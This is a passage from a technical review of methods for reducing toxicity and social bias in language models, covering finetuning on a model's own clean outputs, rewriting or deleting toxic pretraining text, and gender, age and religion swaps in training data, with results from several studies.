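It takes less work to discard the toxic statements and finetune the model on the clean text it already produces. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tried this on five models similar to GPT-3, with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. In the version that worked best, they had the model generate documents without a prompt, kept the quarter that Perspective scored as least toxic, and cut each document in half. They then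 had the model generate four new continuations for each first half, which gave 100,000 texts, and finetuned it on the least toxic 50,000.

For comparison, they finetuned the same models on 150,000 web documents that Perspective rated non-toxic. The table shows the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, again with 25 continuations per prompt.

| Model size | Before finetuning | After filtered web text | After the model's own clean text |
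|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% |

The model's own text worked better at every size, with a third as many documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that this text covers what the model is likely to write, so finetuning on it changes the probabilities of those outputs. Asking the model for kind and respectful text worked less well, probably because a single prompt produced less varied documents. Finetuning on harmless online comments written by people did not help, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxicity probability rose slightly, from 59% to 61%.

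Large models were harder to change. Training the 530-billion-parameter model for five passes through the data instead of three lowered its toxicity probability to 39%, but its average accuracy on nine language tasks fell from 64.6% to 58.8%. Doubling the data lowered the toxicity probability to 41%, with a smaller loss of accuracy.

Human raters also found that finetuning reduced toxicity, but their scores fell by less than Perspective's. They rated the most toxic of 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, finetuning on its own clean text lowered the average human score from 0.44 to 0.36, while Perspective's average fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

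Wang and colleagues also tried adapters, small trainable layers added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. They stopped training when toxicity had fallen about as far as it did with full finetuning, then compared the models' perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. The 530-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 6.27 before finetuning, 7.86 after full finetuning and 7.22 with adapters. Its toxicity probability was 41% with adapters and 43% after full finetuning. Adapters had no clear advantage at 1.3 billion parameters.

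So a model can become considerably less toxic without rewriting. Wang and colleagues compared their method with filtered web text, not with rewriting, so we don't know whether rewrites would have done better. But their results suggest that rewriting could help with toxic prompts. Finetuning the 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own clean text cut the toxicity probability from 51% to 26% on harmless prompts, but only from 90% to 77% on toxic ones. The clean documents had clean openings, so the model got few examples of a civil continuation after a hostile start. Such examples are hard to get by sampling, since models rarely continue a toxic prompt in a non-toxic way, but a rewriter with clear instructions can produce them.

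HONEST's prompts, by contrast, aren't hostile. A model that gives "The woman should work as a" a toxic ending will often give it a clean one on another try. Keeping the clean ending might work as well as having Tulu write a new one, and it would avoid importing Tulu's style. To test this, researchers could finetune two copies of a model on the same prompts and the same amount of text, one with rewritten endings and one with the model's own clean endings.

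### Who should write the rewrites

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared human and machine rewrites as training data for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. People had changed sexist and hateful posts as little as possible to make them no longer sexist or hateful. For hate speech, they had also edited harmless posts into hateful ones. The researchers used Polyjuice, Flan-T5 and ChatGPT to make the same kinds of edits.

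On posts from sources outside the training data, human edits gave the best hate-speech classifiers, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best sexism classifiers. ChatGPT's edits came second to human ones, well ahead of the two smaller models' edits. The main problem was that many machine edits failed to make the intended change. For example, Flan-T5 turned a claim that men are more willing to take risks than women into a claim that they are less willing, which is still a sexist generalisation.

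Two of the researchers checked 100 edits per model for each task without looking at the originals. ChatGPT failed in 14% of cases for sexism and 42% for hate speech. The sexism figure better reflects how often ChatGPT fails to rewrite harmful text, because the hate-speech figure includes harmless posts that it was supposed to make hateful. ChatGPT also changed more than people did, about 12 tokens per sexist post compared with 2.4.

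These findings don't carry over directly to finetuning a text generator. A classifier learns from the contrast between an original and its edit, so small edits are valuable, whereas a generator needs good sentences to learn from and may benefit from freer rewrites. Current models are probably also better rewriters than ChatGPT was in 2023. But the failures still matter, because training on a rewrite that remains sexist teaches a generator to express sexism more politely, which a toxicity score may not detect.

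Rewriting every statement by hand is rarely practical. Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed five minutes to rewrite a film review, and at that rate 19,333 rewrites would take about 1,600 hours. Short statements would take less time, but a machine is still much faster. Llama 3.1 8B processed 3,000 ToxiGen prompts in 6.5 hours.

A capable model should probably write its own rewrites, since finetuning on these seems to disturb its other abilities less. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B scored 60.5% before finetuning, 63.2% after finetuning on its own rewrites, and 58.2% after finetuning on ParaDetox. A model without instruction training may be unable to write them. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ToxiGen statements, so another model must write the rewrites for a model like that, as was done for OPT 1.3B.

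People are most useful for deciding what counts as a successful rewrite, writing examples for the cases that models get wrong, and checking a random sample of the results. If they read 300 rewrites and find no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.

### A checklist for accepting a rewrite

- A judge that didn't write the rewrite finds no harm in it, without having read the original.
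- It doesn't repeat the stereotype in polite or flattering form. A quick test is to name another group in the same sentence and ask whether it now sounds odd.
- It fits the prompt and still mentions the same group.
- It doesn't state anything false in order to be positive.
- It is a complete, natural sentence with no placeholders, stock phrases or unnecessary refusal.
- It is about as long as the original and similar in style, if the researchers want to know which change caused the result.
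- Across the whole dataset, each group gets a similar number of rewrites and a similar range of jobs and qualities. Nobody can check this one rewrite at a time.

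## Rewriting toxic passages in web text before training

Rewriting a model's own harmful statements corrects the model after it has learned to produce them. Researchers can also change the text it learns from. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that comes largely from the web. The people who prepare that text can keep a toxic passage, delete it or replace it with a content rewrite.

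### Deleting or keeping toxic text

Developers commonly delete toxic passages rather than rewrite them. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight strategies for limiting harmful text, including word lists, toxicity classifiers and blacklists of web addresses. They then ran seven filters on web pages and counted the mentions of people that each one removed. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Filters that keep only text resembling Wikipedia or other approved pages removed far more mentions of both groups, and more of men than of women.

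*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines web sentences flagged by at least one of four filters. The same word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had marked for removal. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken deletions may be lower in ordinary web text. A separate safety model also found 2,948 toxic or demeaning sentences that all four filters had passed.

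Deleting toxic text may also leave a model with a poor representation of toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo 1B (2024) on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum with a lot of abuse. The model trained on data that was 10% 4chan posts had a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100 on ToxiGen, compared with 41.4 for the model trained without them. After further training on preference pairs, the model trained with 4chan posts scored 27.5 and the one trained without them scored 38.9. With ordinary finetuning, the gap was much smaller (37.6 against 39.3).

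Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic examples represents toxicity more distinctly from other concepts, which makes toxicity easier to suppress with later training. Their evidence is that simple classifiers recognised toxic text from a model's internal activations more accurately when its training data included 4chan. But the benefit depends on that later training, because the model is more toxic straight after pretraining.

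Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens related to medical knowledge, their test case for an unwanted capability. This reduced the capability with less damage to other capabilities than removing whole documents. With hate speech, removing only the offensive words might leave the claim they accompanied.

### How HSPD rewrites a toxic text

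A rewrite is supposed to remove the toxicity and keep everything else. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, treat this as a search for the smallest edit that changes a classifier's verdict. For a toxic text x, the rewrite x′ is

x′ = argmin c(x, z) over all texts z that the classifier rates non-toxic

where c(x, z) measures how much z differs from x. Under this definition, a text that the classifier still rates toxic is never acceptable, however close it is to the original.

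*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HSPD (hierarchical semantic-preserving detoxification), which instead trades toxicity off against closeness to the original text. The prompt asks the rewriter, Qwen2.5 3B (2024), to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". Its only example changes "a terrible fact" to "a bad fact", which doesn't show the model how to handle a statement about a social group.

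A rewriter with the toxic text in front of it may simply copy the offensive words. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues finetune a smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, on the toxic texts, so that it becomes good at predicting such words. Before the rewriter picks each token, a program compares the two models:

1. It measures the distance δ between their probability distributions for the next token and converts it into a strength α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)), which lies between 0 and 1.
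2. It finds the tokens that the toxic model considers more probable than the rewriter does and selects those with the largest differences. The higher α is, the more tokens it selects.
3. It lowers the rewriter's logit for each selected token by α times the size of the toxic model's logit. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

For example, if δ is 0.5, α is 0.29. If a selected token has a logit of 6 in the toxic model, its logit in the rewriter falls by about 1.7, which cuts its odds relative to an unselected token by 82%. When the two models' predictions agree, α is close to zero and the rewriter generates text almost normally.

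Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, had used a toxic model in a similar way, but on the final output. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on toxic web text and, while another copy was writing, lowered the probability of the words the toxic copy preferred. On 1,225 especially difficult prompts, this reduced the share of toxic continuations from 38.9% to 29.5%. Further training on non-toxic web text reduced it to 11.2%, and the two methods together reduced it to 5.8%. Their method needs both models whenever it generates text, while HSPD needs the toxic model only to prepare the training data.

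HSPD writes 18 candidates for each text, three at each of six temperatures (settings that control how random the choice of tokens is). It keeps the candidate with the highest score:

Score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

Here t is Detoxify's toxicity score for the candidate, and s is a separate model's estimate of how similar the candidate is in meaning to the original. Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight. Suppose the original is "Those idiots from the north can't drive." The values below are invented.

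| Candidate | Toxicity t | Similarity s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those fools from the north can't drive. | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.675 |
| People from the north can't drive. | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.900 |
| Some people find driving difficult. | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.775 |

The second candidate wins, although it repeats the stereotype. The third loses because it drops the stereotype, which changes the meaning. It would win only if λ were above about 0.86.

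This problem occurs in the published examples. One original uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and HSPD's version, "the Jews have taken control", removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory. In another, an angry complaint about foreigners becomes a statement that foreigners "just don't bother me", which reverses the meaning. A corpus rewritten like this would contain fewer insults, but some of its claims about groups would be as prejudiced as before and others would be arbitrary.

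### Results of finetuning on HSPD's rewrites

Shao and colleagues took their toxic texts from a hate-speech dataset, not from a web crawl. They rewrote its statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, then finetuned existing models on a random 640 of the rewrites. For comparison, they tested three other methods:

- LM-Steer changes the model's word representations with a transformation learned from toxic text.
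- DExperts adjusts the model's predictions during generation, using one model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text.
- UniDetox finetunes the model on synthetic non-toxic text.

The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts about the same four categories. Detoxify scored 25 continuations per prompt. The last two columns show MMLU accuracy.

| Model | Original | LM-Steer | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD | MMLU before | MMLU after HSPD |
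|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (2019) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 31.8% | 30.8% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 40.9% | 38.6% |
| OPT 6.7B (2022) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 34.1% | 32.8% |
| Falcon 7B (2023) | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 39.3% | 35.1% |

GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell from 0.54 in the original model to 0.18, and its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The paper's abstract gives lower starting values, 0.42 and 0.43, which are the scores of the best competing methods. Expected maximum toxicity also fell to about 0.2 in the other three models, from 0.58 in Llama 2 and Falcon and 0.77 in OPT.

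The toxic model seems to matter less than the method's design implies. For the three larger models, rewrites with the prompt alone lowered toxicity probability to between 0.18 and 0.25. With Llama 2, a simpler way of subtracting the toxic model's preferences did slightly better than HSPD (0.15). The toxic model made a larger difference with GPT2-XL. When Shao and colleagues generated one rewrite per text, the prompt alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity probability only to 0.48, and adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26.

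The losses on MMLU are small in points, but these models started not far above the 25% that guessing would score. Falcon's drop of about four points is nearly a third of its margin over guessing. GPT2-XL scored so close to 25% that its result provides little evidence about whether finetuning preserves knowledge.

Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the finetuned models. As a partial check on those scores, they counted words typical of the original hate speech in GPT2-XL's output. The count fell by 40%, less than the two-thirds drop in toxicity probability. The check is crude because the word list includes harmless words such as "just" and "think" alongside the slurs.

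The finetuned GPT2-XL also generated shorter and more repetitive text. Empty continuations, which can't be toxic, rose from 1.1% to 1.7%, and continuations of one to ten tokens rose from 3.4% to 7.4%. These increases are too small to explain the result, but the loss of variety may explain more of it. The proportion of distinct word pairs in the 25 continuations for each prompt fell by about half, from 0.43 to 0.22. If the continuations resemble one another, they amount to fewer than 25 independent chances of toxic text, so toxicity probability can fall even if the toxic fraction doesn't. Shao and colleagues don't report the toxic fraction.

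HSPD is intended to clean a corpus before pretraining, but these experiments finetune models already pretrained on unfiltered text. They also compare each finetuned model with its original, not with a copy finetuned on the raw hate speech. To measure the effect of rewriting a pretraining corpus, researchers have to train models from scratch on different versions of it.

### A direct comparison of rewriting and deletion

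In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) did this with small models that learn to fill in missing words. The models resemble the influential 2018 model BERT but take about 30 hours to train on a graphics processor instead of more than 500. The training corpus has 100 million words and includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Even so, automatic classifiers marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read 200 of the flagged sentences and agreed with the classifiers on the vast majority.

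The researchers trained a model on the original corpus and on three altered versions. They measured bias by the model's average score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and performance by its average score on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

| Change to the corpus | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) rewrites the toxic sentences | Fell slightly | Rose slightly |
| Delete the toxic sentences | Fell much more | Fell slightly |
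| Delete as many non-toxic sentences | Fell less than with toxic deletion | Fell slightly |

Deleting clean sentences hurt performance as much as deleting toxic ones but didn't reduce bias as much, so a smaller corpus can't explain all of the reduction in bias from deleting toxic sentences. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because Trhlik and colleagues plot the results as curves without giving exact figures and repeated only their group-swap experiment with different random starting points.

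They were surprised that rewriting helped so little and suggest that Llama may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. This is possible, since a large model trained on web text learns stereotypes from it, and Llama rewrote thousands of sentences. But they didn't test this explanation, and there are at least three others.

The first explanation is that the prompt protects stereotypes already in the text, because it required Llama to make each sentence non-toxic "without changing its meaning". Zhang and colleagues' instruction to preserve the core meaning has the same effect. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the original experiment with a prompt to remove stereotypes and checking whether bias falls. To test whether the rewriter adds bias itself, they could have Llama paraphrase a similar number of clean sentences and check whether bias rises.

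Deletion may also have lowered the score by removing mentions of the groups. A model trained on less text about a group may have no strong preference between a stereotype and its opposite, and both tests count that as unbiased. The clean sentences that Trhlik and colleagues deleted probably mentioned these groups less often, so their control doesn't rule this out. A better control would delete clean sentences that mention the same groups at the same rate.

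Models that perform better tend to be more biased. Across nine small models of this kind, the correlation between performance and bias was 0.83. Rewriting improved performance slightly and deletion reduced it, so part of the difference in bias could come from how well each model had learned the language.

None of this contradicts the HSPD results, because Shao and colleagues measured toxicity, while Trhlik and colleagues measured preferences between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. Polite rewrites can reduce toxicity and leave those preferences almost unchanged.

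### Rewriting at the scale of pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied rewriting to a corpus thousands of times larger. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score each web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote harmful texts in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, producing more than 100 billion tokens. Generating 18 candidates for each text, as HSPD does, would have produced about 1.8 trillion tokens.

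These rewrites are much freer than HSPD's. The rewriter is instructed to add context and explain why the material is sensitive. In one example, an archive page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The original was disturbing but not hateful. The published part of the rewrite explains that racism was involved, but it omits the place, the year and the fact that the victims were Black, even though the rewriter is supposed to preserve information.

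Maini and colleagues rewrote texts with scores of 1 to 3. They turned the worst texts, with scores of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the ethics involved. To test the models, they gave them instruction training that included safety examples, finetuned them on school mathematics, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly every time. Afterwards, they differed:

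| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest texts (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest texts and rewrites | 33.6% |
| The above and refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The above and moral education | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages with a special tag during pretraining lowered the rate further, to about 8%. This method also changes how the model generates text, because a program discards possible continuations that the model associates with the tag. The 8% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of the data alone.

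Deletion reduced bias in the small models of Trhlik and colleagues, but here it made the model easier to misuse, probably because the tests require different things. A model can score well on a stereotype test by having no preference between two sentences, and a lack of training data on the subject may help with that. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise the request as harmful, which is hard if its training data never covered the subject. The 4chan experiment fits this explanation, since training on toxic text made the model better at detecting toxicity. But Maini and colleagues measured compliance with requests for things like malware and fraud, so their results don't show that rewriting reduces insults or stereotypes.

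A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when a model of the same size began training on the rewrites and refusals. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. One trained on the rewrites and refusals from the start, and the others began with safe text only. With ordinary text generation, the models that started on the rewrites and refusals after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before any finetuning, and the model that never trained on them was the least safe. Starting earlier was better for factual knowledge. A model that trained on rewrites from the beginning answered 12.7% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while the one that trained only on safe text answered 6.0%.

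## Swapping the social group in a sentence

Making toxic passages polite does little to reduce stereotypes in text that is already polite, such as news stories in which nearly every executive is "he". Group swaps alter this kind of text so that a model trains on examples linking the same jobs and qualities to different groups.

### How a word list changes a sentence

The simplest program replaces every word on a list with its partner. Lu and colleagues' list had 124 pairs. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, give the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen", which becomes "the man cleaned the kitchen". Most real text is harder, partly because English pronouns don't pair off neatly. "Her" corresponds to "his" in "her teacher" and to "him" in "proud of her". Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, compared two rule-based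 tools, AugLy and TextFlint, with a rewriter they had trained:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | She bent over to kiss her friend's cheek before sliding in next to her. |
| AugLy | He bent over to kiss him friend's cheek before sliding in next to him. |
| TextFlint | (no change) |
| Trained rewriter | He bent over to kiss his friend's cheek before sliding in next to her. |

A program that labels each word's part of speech can avoid "him friend's" because it can distinguish the possessive "her" from the object "her". It still can't determine that the last "her" refers to the friend. AugLy therefore turned both women into men, while the trained rewriter changed only one. Either choice can give good training data if the program applies it consistently, but a passage in which the same person switches between "he" and "she" is of little use.

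### Adding a copy or replacing the original

Researchers can train on both versions of a sentence, which Parihar and colleagues call two-sided augmentation, or only on the swapped one, which they call one-sided. They can also let chance decide which sentences to swap. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about engineers, 80 with "he" and 20 with "she":

| Method | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| No swaps | 80 | 20 |
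| Two-sided: keep every sentence and add a swapped copy | 100 | 100 |
| One-sided: keep only the swapped versions | 20 | 80 |
| Random substitution: swap each sentence with probability 0.5 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Swap only "he" sentences, with probability 0.5 | about 40 | about 60 |

One-sided augmentation turns a skew towards men into an equal skew towards women. That may be useful for finetuning a model that already associates engineers with men, since the new text counters that association, but it can overcorrect. Swapping half of the larger group's sentences can also overshoot. To reach balance here, the program would have to swap 30 of the 80 sentences, not 40.

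Hall Maudslay and colleagues proposed random substitution because, in a duplicated corpus, almost every word occurs an even number of times and the vocabulary is unusually small for the length. They swap whole documents at a time to keep each one coherent. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, note that nobody had shown that duplication does any harm, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues' own results suggest that it does little. They trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, and measured how strongly these linked men with maths and women with art. On Wikipedia text, the link's strength was 1.64 without swaps, 1.06 with swapped copies and 1.05 with random substitution. Substitution still has the advantage that it doesn't double the amount of training text.

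### What to do about names

Those figures come from versions of the method that also swap first names, and swapping names turned out to matter much more. If a program swaps pronouns but not names, Elizabeth is referred to as "he". Lu and colleagues avoided this by leaving a gendered word alone when it refers to a named person. But then "he is a successful and powerful executive" stays unchanged when "he" refers to Tom. If the researchers add the processed copies to the original text, the corpus contains that sentence twice, which can strengthen the link between "he" and "executive".

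Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, using US records of how many boys and girls received each name. Paired names have to be similar both in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender. If the list paired "John" with "Taylor", which both men and women use, swapping a male Taylor for John would not change the gender. If it paired the common name "James" with the rare "Sybil", nearly every "Sybil" in the new corpus would be a replacement for "James", so "Sybil" would become another marker of male contexts.

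With random substitution on Wikipedia, the link between gender and maths or art was still 1.45 when the program left names alone, compared with 1.05 when it swapped them. Swapping names also weakened indirect associations, such as one between "football" and "business" that exists only because both words tend to appear near male ones. These results are for word embeddings, so they don't measure how much swapping names would change the text a language model writes.

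### Typical failures

The examples below come from real text. Tokpo and Calders found the first two by running Hall Maudslay and colleagues' word list on online biographies. Qian and colleagues' crowd workers produced the third. The last two come from *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025), which also swaps ages and religions.

| Original | After the swap |
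|---|---|
| "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" | "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy" |
| Laura, "after teaching herself some Python" | Anthony, "after teaching herself some Python" |
| Queen Victoria and her mother | King Victor and his mother |
| "spoiling our children" | "spoiling our midlevels" |
| a teacher whom a "catholic school" fired | a teacher whom a "muni school" fired |

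The list fails on "bachelor" because it can't distinguish an unmarried man from a degree, and on "herself" because whoever compiled it forgot to include the word. A longer list would fix the omission but might make the ambiguity worse, since the added words may have several meanings too.

The King Victor passage fails differently, because it is fluent but false. It says that social convention requires an unmarried young king to live with his mother. Qian and colleagues accept such false statements as part of the method, but advise against using it where facts matter, such as in training a misinformation detector. One false sentence will hardly change what a model learns about the British monarchy, but swapping the groups in half of an encyclopedia might.

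In the last example, the group matters to the meaning. The school dismissed the teacher after an obituary revealed that she had a female partner, and readers understand the story partly through what they know about Catholic teaching. Replacing "Catholic" with "Muni", a word for a Hindu sage, makes the sentence absurd. "Hindu" would make it grammatical, but would attribute a Catholic school's action to a Hindu one.

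Word lists also miss references that contain no listed word. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, researchers asked a large language model to make a comment about Muslim women and headscarves "not about Muslims", and it wrote about Jewish men and yarmulkes. No word list would have produced that swap, but it changes gender as well as religion, because customs about dress often differ between men and women. If a model treats the two comments differently, religion may not be the reason. The researchers used these rewrites to test toxicity classifiers, where changing both attributes at once would matter as much as it does in training.

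### Rewriters that learn from examples

A model trained on many correct swaps can take context into account. Qian and colleagues had 524 crowd workers write examples over five months. Their dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs of original and swapped passages, 70% of them about gender and the rest divided about equally between race or ethnicity and age. They then finetuned BART, a model that turns one text into another. The finetuned model receives a passage, a word that refers to someone, and the group that person should belong to. It changes the words that refer to that person and is supposed to leave the other words unchanged.

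On average, its output differed from a human rewrite by 5.2 words, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint. It can handle words that list makers often leave out, such as "black", which usually describes a colour. It still makes small mistakes, such as "A Asian Austin Powers". When it had to turn an eleven-year-old into a young adult, it changed the age to twenty and also changed "boys my age" to "men my age", which the crowd worker had overlooked.

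To test the effect on a model, Qian and colleagues ran the rewriter over the training corpus of RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, and trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch. The cleanest comparison is between two models they trained on a 16-gigabyte corpus with and without swaps:

| Measure | Group | Without swaps | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of group descriptions that the model treats differently (lower is better) | Gender | 36.1% | 19.9% |
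| | Race | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| | Age | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| CrowS-Pairs (50% is neutral) | Gender | 52.3% | 51.9% |
| | Race | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| | Age | 50.6% | 63.2% |

Average performance on six language tasks hardly changed. The bias results were good on one test and mixed on the other, where the age score became much worse. Qian and colleagues suggest that the rewriter handles age poorly because text can express it in many ways. "I was born 25 years ago", for example, doesn't contain an age word. With ten times as much text, the age score on CrowS-Pairs improved and the race score got worse, so neither change reliably shows what swapping does.

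They also finetuned classifiers on swapped text. On average, these classifiers changed their answers 0.84 percentage points less often when the social group of a person in a test sentence was swapped. But the same rewriter produced the swaps for training and for the test, so the classifiers may have adapted partly to patterns in its rewrites.

Crowd workers are expensive, and a new language or social group would require new examples. Tokpo and Calders therefore create training pairs by repairing the output of a word list:

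1. A program swaps words and names with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' lists.
2. ELECTRA, a model trained to recognise words that don't belong in a text, marks the ones that look out of place.
3. BART replaces the marked words with something that fits the context.
4. A classifier discards any text that still appears to be about the original gender.
5. The researchers finetune another copy of BART on the remaining pairs.

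The repairs make the rewriter much more reliable. On biographies, the finished rewriter changed the apparent gender in 99% of cases, compared with 66% for a version trained on unrepaired word-list output. But repaired text can still be inaccurate. In one biography, the word list turned "her Bachelor of Nursing" into "his Spinster of Nursing", which the repair changed to "his Master of Nursing". The final version is grammatical, so a fluency score would count it as a success, but it changes the degree from a bachelor's to a master's.

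*FairFlow* (Tokpo and Calders, 2024) also removes the need for a handmade word list. A user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier finds other words that BERT represents in a similarly gendered way, and a second network alters the gendered part of each word's representation to find its counterpart. This produces sensible pairs like "heir" and "heiress" but also pairs "Jesus" with "Mary". The program then repairs the swapped text and trains a rewriter much as before.

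FairFlow's rewrites of biographies, online comments and court cases were more fluent than word-list swaps, but they weren't better at reducing bias. A classifier trained on the comments caught different shares of the toxic comments about men and about women. The gap was 0.12 without swaps, 0.01 with plain word-list swaps and 0.04 with FairFlow. A version of FairFlow that used the handmade word list had the smallest gap, 0.005, so repairing the text seems to help, while finding the words automatically seems to work less well than using the handmade list.

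The only published evidence for religion is one sentence about a man who converted from Orthodoxy to Roman Catholicism in 1579. FairFlow changed the sentence to say that he converted to Sunni Islam. Llama 3 8B (2024), prompted to make the same kind of swap, changed it to say that he converted from Islam to Islam. Both versions are false, though FairFlow's is better English.

### Letting a model reject a swap

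All of these rewriters try to swap every sentence they receive, which is a weakness. Görge and colleagues add the option of leaving a sentence alone. Their corpus has 50 million tokens of news, Wikipedia and other web text. They first remove sentences with strong stereotypes and then compare two ways of swapping the rest.

The plain method replaces words for the largest group with randomly chosen words for a smaller one, in half of the sentences that contain them. It uses part-of-speech labels to get pronouns right. The stricter method works as follows:

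1. It skips any sentence that contains a year or a word such as "president", "war" or "died", because a swap there would probably falsify a fact.
2. It calculates how many swaps are needed for balance and aims for that number.
3. A language model picks the replacement word in 80% of cases. The other 20% are random, for variety.
4. A language model compares the new sentence with the original and rejects it if it is ungrammatical or factually wrong.

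One person then checked 100 sentences for each attribute. Leaving a sentence unchanged counted as correct if a swap would have been inappropriate. Imbalance is the distance between the groups' shares of mentions and equal shares. Male words made up 71.6% of the gendered words, 21.6 points above half, so the original imbalance for gender was 0.216.

| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance before | Imbalance after | Reduction | Correct decisions |
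|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 | 0.216 | 0.121 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Stricter | 80,000 | 0.216 | 0.080 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 | 0.355 | 0.054 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Stricter | 1,300 | 0.355 | 0.334 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 | 0.409 | 0.217 | 47% | 6% |
| Religion | Stricter | 1,200 | 0.409 | 0.378 | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the stricter method is better. The plain method changed more than twice as many sentences but left a larger imbalance, probably because it overcorrected. Swapping half of the male words would leave men with about 36% of the total, an imbalance of 0.14 towards women, close to the measured 0.121.

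For age and religion, the gain in quality comes mostly from leaving sentences unchanged. The improvements are too large to be chance, even with 100 sentences and one checker. However, the stricter method changed only about 2% of the sentences that mention age, so most of its correct decisions were probably decisions not to swap. A program that never swapped anything might score nearly as well, so the 78% for age doesn't mean that 78% of the new sentences are usable.

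The plain method's 85% reduction for age is just as misleading. The measure counts words whether or not they make sense in context, so "spoiling our midlevels" counts as a mention of middle-aged people. With more than three quarters of the decisions wrong, much of the new balance comes from sentences like that one.

The checks also miss errors. The stricter method turned the Catholic school into a Hindu school, and it let through a news report in which a real investor changes from "he" to "she". Some of the problems with religion may come from the researchers' instructions to the model. In one example, they recommend changing "The Buddhist monk meditated daily" to "The Jewish monk meditated daily" because it "flows well". Judaism has no established tradition of monks, so a model that follows this example will produce grammatical but odd sentences.

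Görge and colleagues found that finetuning models on cleaner swaps did not reliably make them less biased. Data quality is therefore worth checking, but checking it can't replace testing the model.

### Why gender is the easy case

English speakers often have to mention gender whether or not it is relevant. In "The engineer said she would review the code", the grammar requires a pronoun, and "he" would work equally well. Writers usually mention someone's age or religion because it is relevant, so changing it makes the rest of the sentence fit less well. Görge and colleagues found about 510,000 sentences with gendered words in their corpus, compared with 55,000 that mention age and 22,000 that mention religion.

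Gendered words also come in pairs, and the researchers had 142 pairs after discarding unsuitable words. For religion, they had 75 words for Islam, 53 for Christianity and 18 for Buddhism, and many of these have no counterpart in the other religions. Age groups have no fixed boundaries. A grandparent may be 45 or 90, and a parent can belong to any age group. Only 19 words clearly meant middle-aged people.

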